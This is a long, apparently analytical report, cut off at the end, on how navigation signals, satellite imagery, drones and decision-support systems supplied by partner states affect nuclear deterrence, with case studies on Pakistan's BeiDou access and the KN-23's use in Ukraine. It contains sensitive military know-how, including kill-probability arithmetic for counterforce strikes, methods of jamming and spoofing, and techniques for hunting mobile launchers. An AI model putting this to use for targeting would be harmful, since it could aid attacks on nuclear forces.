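# How sensors, communications and AI supplied by partner states affect nuclear deterrence and stability

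## What makes nuclear deterrence stable, and what partners supply

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Besides warheads and missiles, the threat depends on warning of incoming missiles, contact between a government's leaders and its launch crews, and a means of guiding weapons to their targets. Many nuclear-armed states get part of this support from abroad. India and Pakistan are the best-documented case. China is Pakistan's main supplier, while the United States, Russia and Israel supply India. In such a transfer, the supplier is the state that provides a capability, the recipient is the state that gets it, and the rival is the nuclear-armed state the recipient faces.

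### Deterrence by retaliation

A government will refrain from a nuclear attack if it expects devastating retaliation, and it will expect that only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) gives three physical reasons why nuclear weapons are suited to retaliation. They are small and therefore easy to hide, each does so much damage that an attacker must destroy nearly all of them, and missiles carry them through most defences.

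Owning nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack, however. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the American strategist Wohlstetter (1958) distinguished the ability to strike first from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. He disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack. Second-strike capability therefore depends on the residual force, meaning the weapons a state still has after a first strike against it.

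Analysts disagree about how large that residual force must be and how certain retaliation must be. Some hold that even a small chance of losing a city or two restrains any rational government. Others answer that retaliation must be assured, because deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in wartime. Press observes that nearly all nuclear-armed governments have taken the second view of their own forces; China was long the exception and has begun to build a larger, less vulnerable arsenal. The disagreement matters for transfers because a foreign sensor that cuts a rival's chance of retaliating from 95 to 60 percent would weaken the rival's deterrent greatly on the second view but only slightly on the first.

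Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. Better guidance has made it more practical. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of a missile's shots land. Press puts the CEP of the American Minuteman III missile at 183 metres in 1985 and about 120 metres now, and he estimates that the chance of destroying a hardened Russian silo with two warheads has risen from 79 to 96 percent. Cheaper sensors, and software that sorts the data they collect, threaten hidden and mobile weapons. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) concluded that technology is making both hiding and hardening less effective, and they urged the United States to improve its own counterforce weapons. Snyder and Pelopidas responded in a published exchange, *New Era or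 New Error?* (2019), and the size of the effect remains in dispute.

### Two tests of stability

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling described how it breaks down. One side fears an attack and considers striking first, and the other side, knowing this, has more reason to attack. Each round of guessing strengthens a temptation that was too weak to start a war by itself. Pollack (2017) recalls Schelling's comparison with a householder and a burglar who meet with guns drawn, although both would prefer that the burglar leave. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, follows an older RAND study in using "first-strike stability" only for the incentives that the forces themselves create, while crisis stability also includes emotion, miscalculation and misperception.

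Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to enlarge or change its forces because of what the other builds. A force can provide either kind of stability without the other, as a simple example with two states shows.

Suppose that A and B each keep 20 missiles in silos at known positions, with three warheads on each missile, and that a treaty with inspections forbids any change. Neither has a new deployment to answer, but the arrangement is dangerous in a crisis. By firing 14 missiles, A can aim two warheads at every silo in B and still hold six missiles in reserve. If the chance of success is 96 percent per silo, B should expect to keep about one missile (20 × 0.04 = 0.8). If each strike also succeeds or fails independently, B has a 44 percent chance of losing all 20 (0.96 to the twentieth power). At the 1985 figure of 79 percent, B would keep about four missiles and the chance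 of losing everything would be below 1 percent. B can make the same calculation about A. With one warhead per missile the advantage disappears, because A would need 40 missiles to aim two warheads at each silo and has only 20. The United States decided to reduce its land-based missiles to single warheads for this reason, and *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) cites that decision as a typical use of the stability idea.

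In another case, each state has 50 mobile launchers. These are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile, and they survive by moving and hiding. If the other side can find only five at a time, a first strike would leave 45, so neither state gains by striking first. Then A orders reconnaissance satellites and missile interceptors. B cannot know how well they will work in ten years, and new launchers take years to build, so B orders 50 more at once. The pair fails the arms-race test even though neither state would have gained from a first strike at any point.

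The number of weapons is a poor guide to stability. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that cuts in American and Soviet arsenals could increase the incentive to strike first, because the type and basing of the forces mattered more than the total. Clary and Narang (2019), in *India's Counterforce Temptations*, judged that an Indian disarming strike on Pakistan would be exceptionally difficult to carry out, but that Pakistan's fear of one could still cause an arms race and instability in a crisis.

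Acton traces the two kinds of instability to the same fear, which states act on over different timescales. A state that worries about a first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, redeploy existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. China's defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969 because he expected a Soviet attack. Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 after news that Washington had studied a first-strike plan. On this account, the treaty-bound states with vulnerable silos are under pressure too, but the treaty keeps them from acting on it.

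Critics have long objected that governments go to war over politics, and seldom because of the condition of their missiles. Acton accepts this and claims only that, once relations have broken down, nobody should feel pressure to fire first. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, raises a harder problem: Schelling recommended mutual vulnerability as a source of safety, but in the same years he advised leaders to exploit nuclear risk for coercion. A state may want a foreign capability either for safety or for coercion.

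### From detection to survival

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force: operating safely and affordably in peacetime, surviving attack, making and communicating a decision, reaching enemy territory, getting past the defences and destroying the target. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* likewise included surviving decision centres, and a protected flow of information to and from them, alongside the weapons. Sensors have become far more important since then, and when they are included, attack and retaliation involve the same six steps. A partner can contribute to each.

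| Step | In a disarming attack | In retaliation | What a partner can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find launchers, submarines and command posts | Notice incoming missiles | Satellite imagery, undersea sensors, missile-warning radars |
| Identify | Tell launchers from decoys and lorries | Tell an attack from a false alarm | Image-analysis software, data on the rival's forces |
| Decide | Judge whether a strike would disarm the rival | Choose a response, or wait | Decision-support systems, which combine information and suggest actions to commanders |
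| Send the order | Reach every attacking unit on time | Reach surviving units over damaged networks | Secure links, relay satellites, coded locks for weapons |
| Hit | Land close enough to destroy a hard target | Reach a city or a base | Navigation signals, guidance parts, digital maps |
| Survive | Withstand the rival's residual force | Keep weapons, leaders and links working | Air and missile defences, mobile launchers, submarine technology |

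How much the first two steps matter in retaliation depends on the recipient's plans. Under launch on warning, a state fires its nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, so it must detect and identify the attack within minutes. A state with enough weapons sure to survive an attack can wait for the explosions before retaliating. Pollack notes that readiness to launch on warning should discourage an attacker but risks letting a false alarm start a nuclear war.

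The weakest step in an attack limits how much it can destroy. If an attacker can find 30 percent of a rival's mobile launchers and destroy 90 percent of those it finds, it destroys 27 percent of them overall. Better guidance that raises the second figure to 99 percent increases the share destroyed only to about 30 percent, while better sensors that raise the first figure to 90 percent increase it to 81 percent. Out of 50 launchers, about 35 would survive with the better guidance, compared with nine or ten with the better sensors. The same help from a partner can therefore make almost no difference to one recipient and be decisive for another, depending on what each already has.

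### The forms that a transfer takes

A partner can grant access to a signal, stream data, deliver equipment, provide software, share know-how, or lend operators during fighting. The form of support determines who controls the capability, how fast the partner can withdraw it, and whether a rival can see it.

A partner that supplies a navigation signal keeps control of the satellites and can degrade or cut off a restricted service almost at once. A rival cannot tell from the outside whether a missile carries a receiver for the signal. The United States generally keeps its own nuclear weapons independent of such signals because, according to Press, the satellites may not be available in a nuclear war, an enemy may manipulate the signal, and any receiver gives an enemy a way to corrupt the weapon. A state that relies on a partner's signal takes on these same risks and must also trust the partner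 to maintain the service.

A partner that supplies a flow of data has still finer control, because it can choose, delay or blur each image. The Takshashila Institution's *Limits of China-Pakistan Military Interoperability*, a study from an Indian think tank, states that China passed high-resolution imagery of Indian troop movements and air bases to Pakistan over fibre-optic lines during the fighting of May 2025. The claim is hard to check because outsiders can observe little of what passes over such a cable, which also makes the arrangement attractive to both partners.

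The recipient controls the equipment once it is delivered, but the supplier can still limit its use by withholding spare parts and repairs. Lalwani (2023), in *A Threshold Alliance*, reports that Pakistan's American F-16 fighters could become inoperable without American servicing. Withholding support takes months or years to have an effect, although an embargo can stop new deliveries immediately. The United States imposed embargoes on both India and Pakistan during their wars of 1965 and 1971. According to the Takshashila Institution, these hurt Pakistan more because nearly all its hardware was American. A third country that supplies components may also have leverage. For example, the JF-17 fighter, which China and Pakistan produce together, uses a Russian engine. Radars and aircraft are also the easiest transfers for a rival to photograph and count.

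Software can resemble either of the last two forms. A copy on the recipient's own computers will keep running after a quarrel with the supplier, though it will become outdated without updates and new training data. A program that runs on the supplier's servers stops when the supplier cuts the connection. A rival can observe little in either case.

A supplier cannot take back know-how once it has shared it. For example, according to the Takshashila Institution, Pakistan owns Link-17, a network through which its forces exchange sensor data, and developed it with Chinese help. Suppliers therefore have reason to share know-how sparingly, and the same study finds that China restricts access to stealth technology, advanced electronic warfare and high-end command networks. The label "joint" can also overstate how much the recipient contributed to a project. Lalwani judges that Chinese engineers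 did most of the design work on the "joint" JF-17 fighter, with modest contributions from Pakistan.

If the supplier's own personnel run a system or interpret its output for the recipient, the supplier can withdraw them with a single order. While they stay, their presence could draw the supplier into a war, because a rival that wants to stop their work may have to attack them.

These differences affect stability. A recipient that expects to lose a signal or data feed suddenly has a reason to act before that happens. A rival that cannot see what the recipient has received will probably assume the worst and plan on that assumption for years.

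### The same transfer can protect and threaten

A missile-warning radar gives the recipient's leaders time to reach shelter and disperse their forces, but it can also direct interceptors against the few missiles a rival has left after the recipient strikes first. Satellite images show both preparations for an attack and where the rival parks its launchers. A secure link lets a government retaliate without giving local commanders launch authority in advance, but it also lets the government coordinate a surprise attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) describes scholars as divided over how AI affects stability. Some expect earlier and more accurate warning, which would give leaders time to think, while others fear that machines will escalate a conflict before people can step in.

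Whether a partner's help does more to protect the recipient's force or to threaten the rival's depends first on the two arsenals. Protection is the stronger effect when the recipient's force is vulnerable and the rival's is large, dispersed and varied. A warning radar may then save much of the recipient's deterrent, while the rival still has far more weapons than any strike could reach. Press recommends a mix of hardened and mobile weapons partly because a state that has both need not assume the worst about every ambiguous sign. The threat is stronger when the rival has few weapons in few places and the partner supplies the step the recipient lacked for striking them. Without sensors, an accurate missile force is only a modest danger to mobile launchers, but timely imagery increases that danger. Missile defences increase it further, because the recipient may then consider a strike good enough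 even if it leaves the rival three or four missiles.

Press warns against assessing sensors one at a time, because states hunt mobile weapons with combinations of sensors and years of peacetime observation. The warning applies quite strongly to India. According to Clary and Narang, India is acquiring accurate missiles, surveillance platforms, and home-made and imported missile defences, which is more than a purely retaliatory force requires.

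Partner-supplied technology can also alarm a rival more than its actual capability warrants. Press concedes that outsiders cannot measure how well nuclear forces can hide at a given moment compared with how well an opponent can find them, and he doubts that Russian or Chinese officials are certain of it either. An uncertain rival has to respond to what the transfer might make possible, so even a technically weak contribution can lead it to build up its forces. Visible limits on what the technology can do make it less alarming. For example, a radar that faces incoming missiles is less alarming than a feed of images of the rival's garrisons.

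Even a purely protective transfer that secures the recipient's deterrent may make conflict on its border more likely. Under the stability-instability paradox, two states that cannot disarm each other may feel freer to fight below the nuclear level. Kurita argues that in today's rivalries this gives room to the conventionally weaker state that wants to change the status quo, and that its opponent then looks for limited military options of its own, which pushes the risk of nuclear use back up.

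Few of these relationships involve only two nuclear-armed states. Pollack points out that India faces both Pakistan and China, so a step that suits one rivalry can upset the other. China also supplies Pakistan. Much of the public information about the main pairs comes from governments with a stake in the matter.

| Supplier and recipient | Rival | Main capabilities | Public basis |
|---|---|---|---|
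| China to Pakistan | India | Navigation signals, air defences, aircraft, alleged wartime imagery | Arms-transfer records; an Indian account of the imagery |
| United States to India | China, Pakistan | Geospatial data, secure communications | Signed agreements |
| Russia to India | China, Pakistan | Air defences, submarine technology | Announced sales and leases |
| Israel to India | Pakistan, China | Radars, drones | Announced sales |
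| Russia to China | United States | Help with a missile-warning system | Statement by Vladimir Putin in 2019 |
| Russia to North Korea | United States | Air defences; suspected help with satellites and missiles | Statements by South Korean and American officials |
| United States to its allies | Russia, China, North Korea | Trident missiles for Britain; warning data for Japan and South Korea | Agreements and joint statements |

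## Satellite navigation and missile accuracy

A partner's navigation signal helps with one step of an attack, hitting the target. China reportedly gives Pakistan access to its military signal, and Russia may have helped North Korea's missiles keep using satellite navigation despite jamming. This help is much more valuable for conventional warheads than for nuclear ones, whose larger explosions make up for a wide miss.

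### How a missile steers

Most guided missiles carry an inertial navigation system, which calculates the missile's position without outside signals. Accelerometers measure changes of speed, gyroscopes track direction, and a computer adds up the changes from a known launch point. No enemy can jam the system, but its small errors accumulate. If its speed reading for a ballistic missile is off by one metre per second when the engine stops, and the missile then coasts for five minutes, the warhead lands roughly 300 metres off target. A cruise missile is under power all the way, often for most of an hour, and a steady error of half a metre per second would put it 1.5 kilometres off course after 50 minutes.

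Satellite fixes correct the drift in a missile's inertial guidance system. Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver converts the delay of each signal into a distance. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A fix may be several metres out, but the errors do not build up during the flight. The guidance computer steers continuously by the inertial system and uses the fixes to correct it. Late fixes help only if the missile can still steer. If the missile loses the signal, the error grows again from the last good fix, so jamming near the target reduces accuracy less than jamming throughout the flight.

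The American GPS, Russia's GLONASS, the European Union's Galileo and China's BeiDou all provide global coverage. Each has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one for authorised users. *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) describes two ways of attacking a receiver. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with noise on the same frequency. A spoofer imitates a satellite's identifying code and feeds the receiver false data. A jammed missile falls back on inertial guidance, but a spoofed one may steer by the false position.

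Encryption protects against spoofing better than against jamming. An enemy without the key cannot generate a valid signal, but may be able to record the real one and rebroadcast it with a delay. Stronger signals, separate frequencies and antennas that suppress transmissions from the jammer's direction help receivers resist jamming. Such antennas also help receivers that use unencrypted signals.

Assured access is a separate benefit. The owner of a system can degrade the open signal without affecting authorised users, as the United States did with GPS until 2000. *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022) reports that this added errors of about 50 metres horizontally and 100 metres vertically for civilian users. It also reports that the European Union planned to put Galileo's restricted service on a band that overlapped the military GPS signal, which would have prevented the United States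 from jamming Galileo in wartime without jamming its own signal. The Europeans agreed to move the service. A state that relies on open signals has to expect that the owner, as well as its enemy, may degrade or jam them.

The restricted signal may also be more precise. PSSI, a Czech think tank, put the accuracy of BeiDou's open service at better than 10 metres and cited an estimate of up to 0.1 metres for the encrypted service. For most missiles, that difference matters much less than one might expect from these figures.

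### What accuracy is worth

Suppose that a warhead destroys its target if it lands within a distance R. If the misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, equally in all directions, the chance that one missile succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, which matches the definition of the CEP. Halving the CEP multiplies the exponent by four. The formula assumes that the missile works, gets past any defences and is aimed at the right place. If half the missiles fail on the way, the true chance is half of P.

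R depends on the warhead and on how much the target can withstand. The table uses 500 metres for a nuclear warhead against a military target and 50 metres for a conventional warhead against a soft target, such as a parked launcher. For a nuclear attack on a city, any explosion within 3 kilometres of the aim point counts as a success. These are round figures for illustration.

| CEP | Nuclear, military target (R = 500 m) | Conventional, soft target (R = 50 m) | Nuclear, city (R = 3,000 m) |
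|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 16% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 250 m | 94% | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 75 m | Almost 100% | 27% | Almost 100% |
| 50 m | Almost 100% | 50% | Almost 100% |

Greater accuracy makes the largest military difference for conventional missiles. For a 90 percent chance of destroying the soft target, an attacker would need more than 1,300 conventional missiles with a CEP of 1,000 metres, but only eight with a CEP of 75 metres. The number of nuclear missiles needed against the military target falls from 14 at 1,000 metres to one at 250 metres, and further improvement adds little unless the target is very hard. Against a city, even the least accurate nuclear missile in the table is accurate enough.

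A state that wants only to retaliate against cities therefore gains almost nothing from a partner's navigation signal. The signal matters most for conventional attacks on nuclear forces, which are particularly dangerous in a crisis. A government might order such an attack more readily than a nuclear strike. The victim would lose part of its deterrent even though no nuclear weapon had exploded, and would then have to decide whether to use the rest.

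Such attacks still have limits. A buried shelter might survive anything but a hit within 5 metres, and a missile with a CEP of 50 metres has a 0.7 percent chance of landing that close. The attacker also has to know where the target is, and navigation signals do not provide that information.

The formula also shows why the extra precision of an encrypted signal adds little. Suppose a missile's other errors give it a CEP of 40 metres. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a 10-metre navigation error raises the total only to about 41 metres. The chance of destroying the soft target is 64 percent with that error and 66 percent without it. For such a missile, the main benefit of an encrypted signal is that it may still work in a war.

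### Pakistan's access to BeiDou

Published accounts date Pakistan's use of BeiDou, or its access to the restricted service, to 2013, 2014 or 2018. Much of the disagreement comes from writers treating separate events as one.

China and Pakistan signed a deal to introduce BeiDou in Pakistan during Premier Li Keqiang's visit in May 2013, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. Dawn, another Pakistani paper, reported that a Chinese company would build a network of ground stations to improve the system's accuracy in the country. Millner and colleagues say the network consists of five stations and a processing centre. Such stations improve positioning accuracy mainly in the area around them, so they could help Pakistan survey its launch sites precisely but would probably do less for a missile far inside India.

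Sources give two explanations for the 2014 date. The Week's *China’s ‘full’ BeiDou navigation system to boost accuracy of Pakistan’s missiles?* (2020) reports that BeiDou set up a network covering Karachi that year. South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that Pakistan switched from GPS to BeiDou that year. Neither step would have required the encrypted signal.

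The 2018 date for Pakistan's access to BeiDou's military service comes from the publication date of a newspaper article. In *China's 'Belt and Road' plan in Pakistan takes a military turn*, published in the New York Times, Abi-Habib (2018) wrote that Pakistan was the only country other than China with access, but gave no source and no date for the grant. Millner and colleagues cited the article for the situation "as of December 2018". Sewall and colleagues then cited Millner and colleagues for a report that China had given Pakistan access in December 2018. Lalwani instead places the access in 2013, after the ground-station agreement.

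The best-supported dates are 2013 for the ground stations and some time before 19 December 2018 for the restricted signal, if Abi-Habib's information was right. Pakistan's Foreign Office responded to the article by denying that the investment programme it described, the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, had any military dimension. The reply, as reported in Radio Farda's *Pakistan Denies Chinese Infrastructure Projects Have Military Dimensions*, did not address BeiDou. Pakistan may no longer be BeiDou's only foreign military user. Sewall and colleagues cite Chinese military sources who claimed that Iran had gained access after an agreement in 2021.

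There is even less evidence about the missiles themselves. Lalwani writes that the Ra'ad-II and Babur cruise missiles and the Ababeel ballistic missile "appear" to depend increasingly on BeiDou, and that the restricted service also supports the Fatah-I guided rocket. According to Janes, a defence publisher, Pakistan's military described the guidance of a new Ra'ad-II variant only as "state-of-the-art". In *Pakistan conducts training launch of Fatah-II missile*, Mandal writes that the Fatah-II, a conventional missile with a range of 400 kilometres, has inertial and satellite navigation, a 365-kilogram warhead and a CEP of 50 metres or less. Mandal does not say whose satellites it uses. At that accuracy, four missiles would have a 94 percent chance of destroying the soft target in the table, provided all four arrived.

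The Babur can also correct its course in flight without a satellite signal. According to Quwa, a website that covers Pakistan's armed forces, the missile compares the ground below with a stored elevation map and, near the target, matches camera images with stored pictures. These methods require good maps and images beforehand, which a partner can also supply.

China also sold Pakistan a tracking system for missile tests, which may improve the missiles' accuracy. Engineers who can record a warhead's path precisely can find the source of its errors and correct them. Chen linked the system to work on missiles with several warheads in *China provides tracking system for Pakistan’s missile programme*.

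### North Korea's KN-23 in Ukraine

Russia's use of North Korean missiles provides rare combat evidence of how interference can affect accuracy. The KN-23 is a short-range ballistic missile that travels on a mobile launcher and can manoeuvre in flight. Russia began firing KN-23s and the related KN-24 at Ukraine in late 2023. In February 2024 Ukraine's prosecutor general said that only two of 24 missiles had been "relatively accurate".

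A year later, *Exclusive-Ukraine sees marked improvement in accuracy of Russia's North Korean missiles* (Reuters, 2025) reported a senior Ukrainian military source as saying that accuracy had suddenly improved from 1–3 kilometres to 50–100 metres in all of the more than 20 missiles that had struck in the preceding weeks. A senior government official confirmed the finding, which was based on comparing each point of impact with the presumed target nearby. The military source added that examiners had found no design changes in the debris, though very little of it was left. Reuters could not independently verify the claim. Russia and North Korea had denied any arms deals.

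Later reports add less support than their number suggests. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) cites an unnamed state's claim that Russian data on the missiles' performance had led to better guidance. The report is by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven countries that took over the work of a United Nations panel after Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Elsewhere, the report cites the Reuters article for the same improvement. North Korea's foreign ministry condemned the report as a violation of sovereignty, according to *North Korea Slams Report on Country's Cooperation With Russia as Sovereignty Breach* (2025), an article by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

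*The KN-23 Goes to War*, an August 2026 analysis published by the American website 38 North, traces almost all the public information to Ukrainian officials. These officials have radar tracks and wreckage, but they also have an interest in alarming South Korea and other potential supporters. The analysis notes that the head of Ukrainian military intelligence and an unnamed state on the monitoring team described the Russian repair in identical words, so one may have been the source for the other. However, it also mentions a report that officials outside Ukraine had corroborated the improvement.

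The measurements also have weaknesses. Ukraine cannot know exactly where Russia aimed each missile, and damage from an interceptor or a manoeuvre to avoid one can push a missile off course. 38 North still accepts that there was an accuracy problem, because the gap between the early and late figures is at least 450 metres and may be almost 3 kilometres.

It attributes the gap to jamming. A KN-23 using only inertial guidance should be accurate to 500–1,500 metres at best, and less accurate when it manoeuvres or flies near its maximum range, which fits the early results. A French study of craters on a North Korean target island, published before Russia received any of the missiles, had found an accuracy of about 35–90 metres, which fits the later results. On this reading, Ukrainian jammers probably cut the missiles off from satellite fixes, and Russia then helped to overcome the jamming, so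 the accuracy was "restored" rather than improved.

The argument is persuasive but indirect, because nobody outside the programme has publicly shown that the KN-23 uses satellite navigation. Yang Uk, a South Korean weapons expert, told Reuters that better targeting information for the crews or new Russian guidance parts could also explain the change. Russia would have been well placed to solve a jamming problem, because it operates GLONASS and has to protect its own similar missiles from the same Ukrainian jammers. 38 North gives less weight to unsourced claims that Russian engineers studied measurements transmitted by every missile in flight, because missiles fired in combat do not normally carry the transmitting equipment. It is also cautious about a July 2026 report of accuracy within 1–5 metres. Such accuracy would require a seeker that homes on the target, and no other report supports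 the claim.

North Korea says it can put nuclear warheads on its short-range missiles. A nuclear KN-23 with an R of 500 metres would have a 2 to 16 percent chance of destroying a military target at the early accuracy and an almost 100 percent chance at the later one. Better accuracy would also allow a smaller warhead. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so a missile with a CEP of 100 metres needs only about one-sixteenth of the power of one with a CEP of 250 metres to have the same 94 percent chance of destroying the target.

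If 38 North is right, North Korean planners already had this accuracy on an undisturbed test range. They may now be able to keep it in a war, despite South Korean and American jamming, provided the repair has reached the missiles at home, which is plausible but unproven. With a range of about 800 kilometres, the KN-23 cannot threaten America's main nuclear forces, but it can threaten the air bases in South Korea from which allied aircraft would hunt North Korean launchers. Keeping its accuracy under jamming would therefore give both sides more reason to strike early, the North to hit the bases and the allies to destroy the launchers. Improving accuracy from 100 to 50 metres would also make a conventional KN-23 more effective, raising its chance of destroying a soft target from 16 to 50 percent.

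### How much the partner's signal adds

Some Indian analysts see Pakistan's access to BeiDou as a direct threat to India's nuclear forces. Kartik Bommakanti, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argued that this access would strengthen Pakistani precision strikes "geared towards counterforce attacks". An article in South Asian Voices also predicts more precise Pakistani missiles and drones, and describes the wider space partnership as a danger to stability.

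Much of this accuracy is available without China's permission. Millner and colleagues judge the four global systems roughly comparable when a receiver relies on satellites alone. Ordinary commercial chips can receive all four. A missile designer can combine these open signals with a good inertial system, and a cruise missile can add terrain and image matching. Even if China had never shared its encrypted signal, Pakistan could have built missiles accurate enough, in peacetime conditions, for conventional strikes.

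In wartime, however, the KN-23 case supports the Indian concern. If jamming raised the Fatah-II's CEP from 50 to 500 metres, its chance of destroying a soft target would fall from 50 percent to 0.7 percent, making the missile nearly useless for conventional counterforce. A signal that resisted Indian jamming could prevent most of that loss. The benefit would be largest for conventional ballistic missiles, smaller for cruise missiles that can match terrain, and negligible for nuclear retaliation against cities. No public evidence shows how well BeiDou's restricted service would perform against Indian jammers, and better antennas might provide much of the same benefit with open signals.

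Pakistan also had a defensive reason to want a second system. In The Express Tribune's *China calling* (2013), the former air force pilot Kaiser Tufail argued that Pakistan could not count on GPS in a conflict that might turn nuclear. Accurate conventional missiles could give Pakistan's leaders a non-nuclear way to respond to an Indian attack. But the Fatah-4, a conventional cruise missile, is a variant of the Babur, which Pakistan developed for nuclear deterrence, so an Indian radar operator might not know which of the two was approaching.

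The same reasoning applies to Russia, which agreed in 2010 to share GLONASS's high-precision signal with India, according to Millner and colleagues. Given India's wider build-up of sensors and missile defences, a gain in Indian accuracy probably worries Pakistan more than an equal Pakistani gain worries India.

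## Surveillance of mobile missiles and submarines

Accurate missiles are of little use unless the attacker can find the target. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to find than silos and airfields because they move. Pakistan's land-based missiles travel on mobile launchers, and both India and Pakistan are developing missiles for submarines. Partners have supplied much of the equipment used to find and hide these weapons. Israel, the United States and commercial satellite firms help India to search, while China launches imaging satellites for Pakistan and builds submarines for it.

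### Hunting a launcher

Forces hunting mobile missiles begin in peacetime by finding the launchers' base, which needs garages, fuel, repair shops, guards and a warhead store, and takes months to build. They then have to watch the base continuously or very often to notice a launcher leaving. Once it leaves, they must follow it or find it again wherever it stops. Finally, they pass its position to a crew whose weapon must arrive before the launcher drives out of reach of the explosion.

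These tasks need different amounts of detail. An image's resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. A launcher 15 metres long and 3 metres wide fills about one pixel at a resolution of 6 metres, five at 3 metres and 500 at 0.3 metres. The table is based on Clary and Narang's comparison of India's sensors with what each task requires.

| Task | Sensor and resolution | Main limit |
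|---|---|---|
| Find hangars and fixed radars | Optical, about 6 m | Almost useless for vehicles |
| Notice support vehicles coming or going at a missile base | Optical, 3–5 m | Daylight and clear sky only |
| Confirm a launcher at a known spot | Radar, 1 m | Needs the spot in advance |
| Tell one missile or aircraft type from another, and spot some decoys | Optical, 0.3–1 m | Daylight and clear sky only |
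| Tell a Pakistani F-16 from an F-7, which probably has no nuclear role | Radar, 0.25 m | Few satellites, so long gaps |
| Follow a launcher on the road | Moving-target radar on a drone | The drone has to survive |

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses, which pass through cloud and work at night. They combine the echoes from a long stretch of orbit, as if one huge antenna had collected them, to produce a sharp picture of anything that stands still. A moving lorry changes the frequency of its echo, so it appears smeared or in the wrong place. Moving-target radar uses this change to separate the echoes of vehicles from those of motionless ground, but it loses a vehicle that stops.

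A satellite in low orbit can see a given place for only a few minutes at a time, whereas a drone can circle over it for many hours. Clary and Narang describe how a single Indian drone might loiter over a large storage complex, detect each vehicle that drives out, and then switch radar modes to image it while it is still moving. In busy areas, the radar could probably distinguish a large launcher from ordinary lorries. Satellites can also detect moving targets, but their short passes make this much less useful to a military.

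Drones are the best tool for following a mobile launcher but also the easiest to shoot down. In 2018 India's long-range drones were vulnerable only to Pakistani fighters and a small number of Chinese-made surface-to-air missiles, according to Clary and Narang. NDTV's *China May Be Turning Pak Into A Military Nightmare For India* reports that Pakistan now has Chinese HQ-9P long-range and LY-80 medium-range systems. A partner that sells air defences therefore also helps to hide launchers, although a missile battery next to a storage site may reveal the site's location.

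### The cost of losing sight

If a launcher leaves a known point and can drive in any direction at speed v, then after time t it is somewhere inside a circle with the area

A = π(vt)²

A launcher moving at 40 km/h can be up to 6.7 kilometres away after 10 minutes, anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After 90 minutes it can be up to 60 kilometres away, and the circle covers about 11,300 square kilometres. The area is 81 times larger after nine times the delay because it grows with the square of the elapsed time.

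The delay between the last reliable sighting of a launcher and the weapon's impact includes the time needed to download and interpret an image, get a decision and fly the weapon to its target. A cruise missile travelling at 850 km/h takes 28 minutes to cover 400 kilometres, and in that time the launcher can drive 19 kilometres.

An attacker could try to make up for an outdated position with a bigger explosion. If one nuclear warhead wrecks any unsheltered launcher within 2 kilometres, covering the whole circle where a single launcher could be would take at least 11 warheads after 10 minutes and 900 after 90 minutes. In 2018 India had an estimated 130 to 140 warheads in total. With conventional missiles that destroy a launcher within 50 metres, the attacker would need nearly 18,000 after only 10 minutes.

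This is partly why Clary and Narang expect that an Indian disarming strike would have to be nuclear, so that the blast radius would make up for poor intelligence. Vice Admiral Vijay Shankar, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, has argued that conventional weapons would be enough. The arithmetic supports his argument only for launchers that are parked and under observation at the time.

The circle overstates the area because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads. If a launcher has to drive 13 kilometres on winding roads to get 10 kilometres away, the radius after 90 minutes falls to 46 kilometres and the area to about 6,700 square kilometres. If that area has one kilometre of suitable road for every ten square kilometres, the searchers have about 670 kilometres of road to check. After 10 minutes they would have about eight kilometres, which one drone could search.

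Cloud makes the search harder. When there were few commercial satellites, a week or two could pass between usable pictures of a site. Even if a satellite passes over every day, cloud on half its passes would leave a one in eight chance of getting no usable pictures in any three-day period.

Decoys add to the number of targets, and they are cheap because a launcher looks much like a large lorry. Clary and Narang recall that in 1991 American and allied aircraft made nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The crews believed they had destroyed about 80, but they probably destroyed none and hit decoys and fuel tankers instead. They also had no prewar survey of the launch sites and hiding places, whereas India has probably been studying Pakistan's for decades.

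A state can hide mobile launchers in tunnels, but digging on that scale is very hard to conceal. Outside analysts claim to have found several possible underground warhead stores in Pakistan on commercial satellite images. Some of these sites look large enough for dozens of launchers. An attacker who has found the entrances still cannot tell how many launchers are inside, if any, and might have to use a warhead on each entrance.

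To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker also has to know where all the launchers are at the same time. If it has a 90 percent chance of knowing where each of 20 launchers is, independently of the others, it has only a 12 percent chance of knowing where all 20 are.

### India's view of Pakistan

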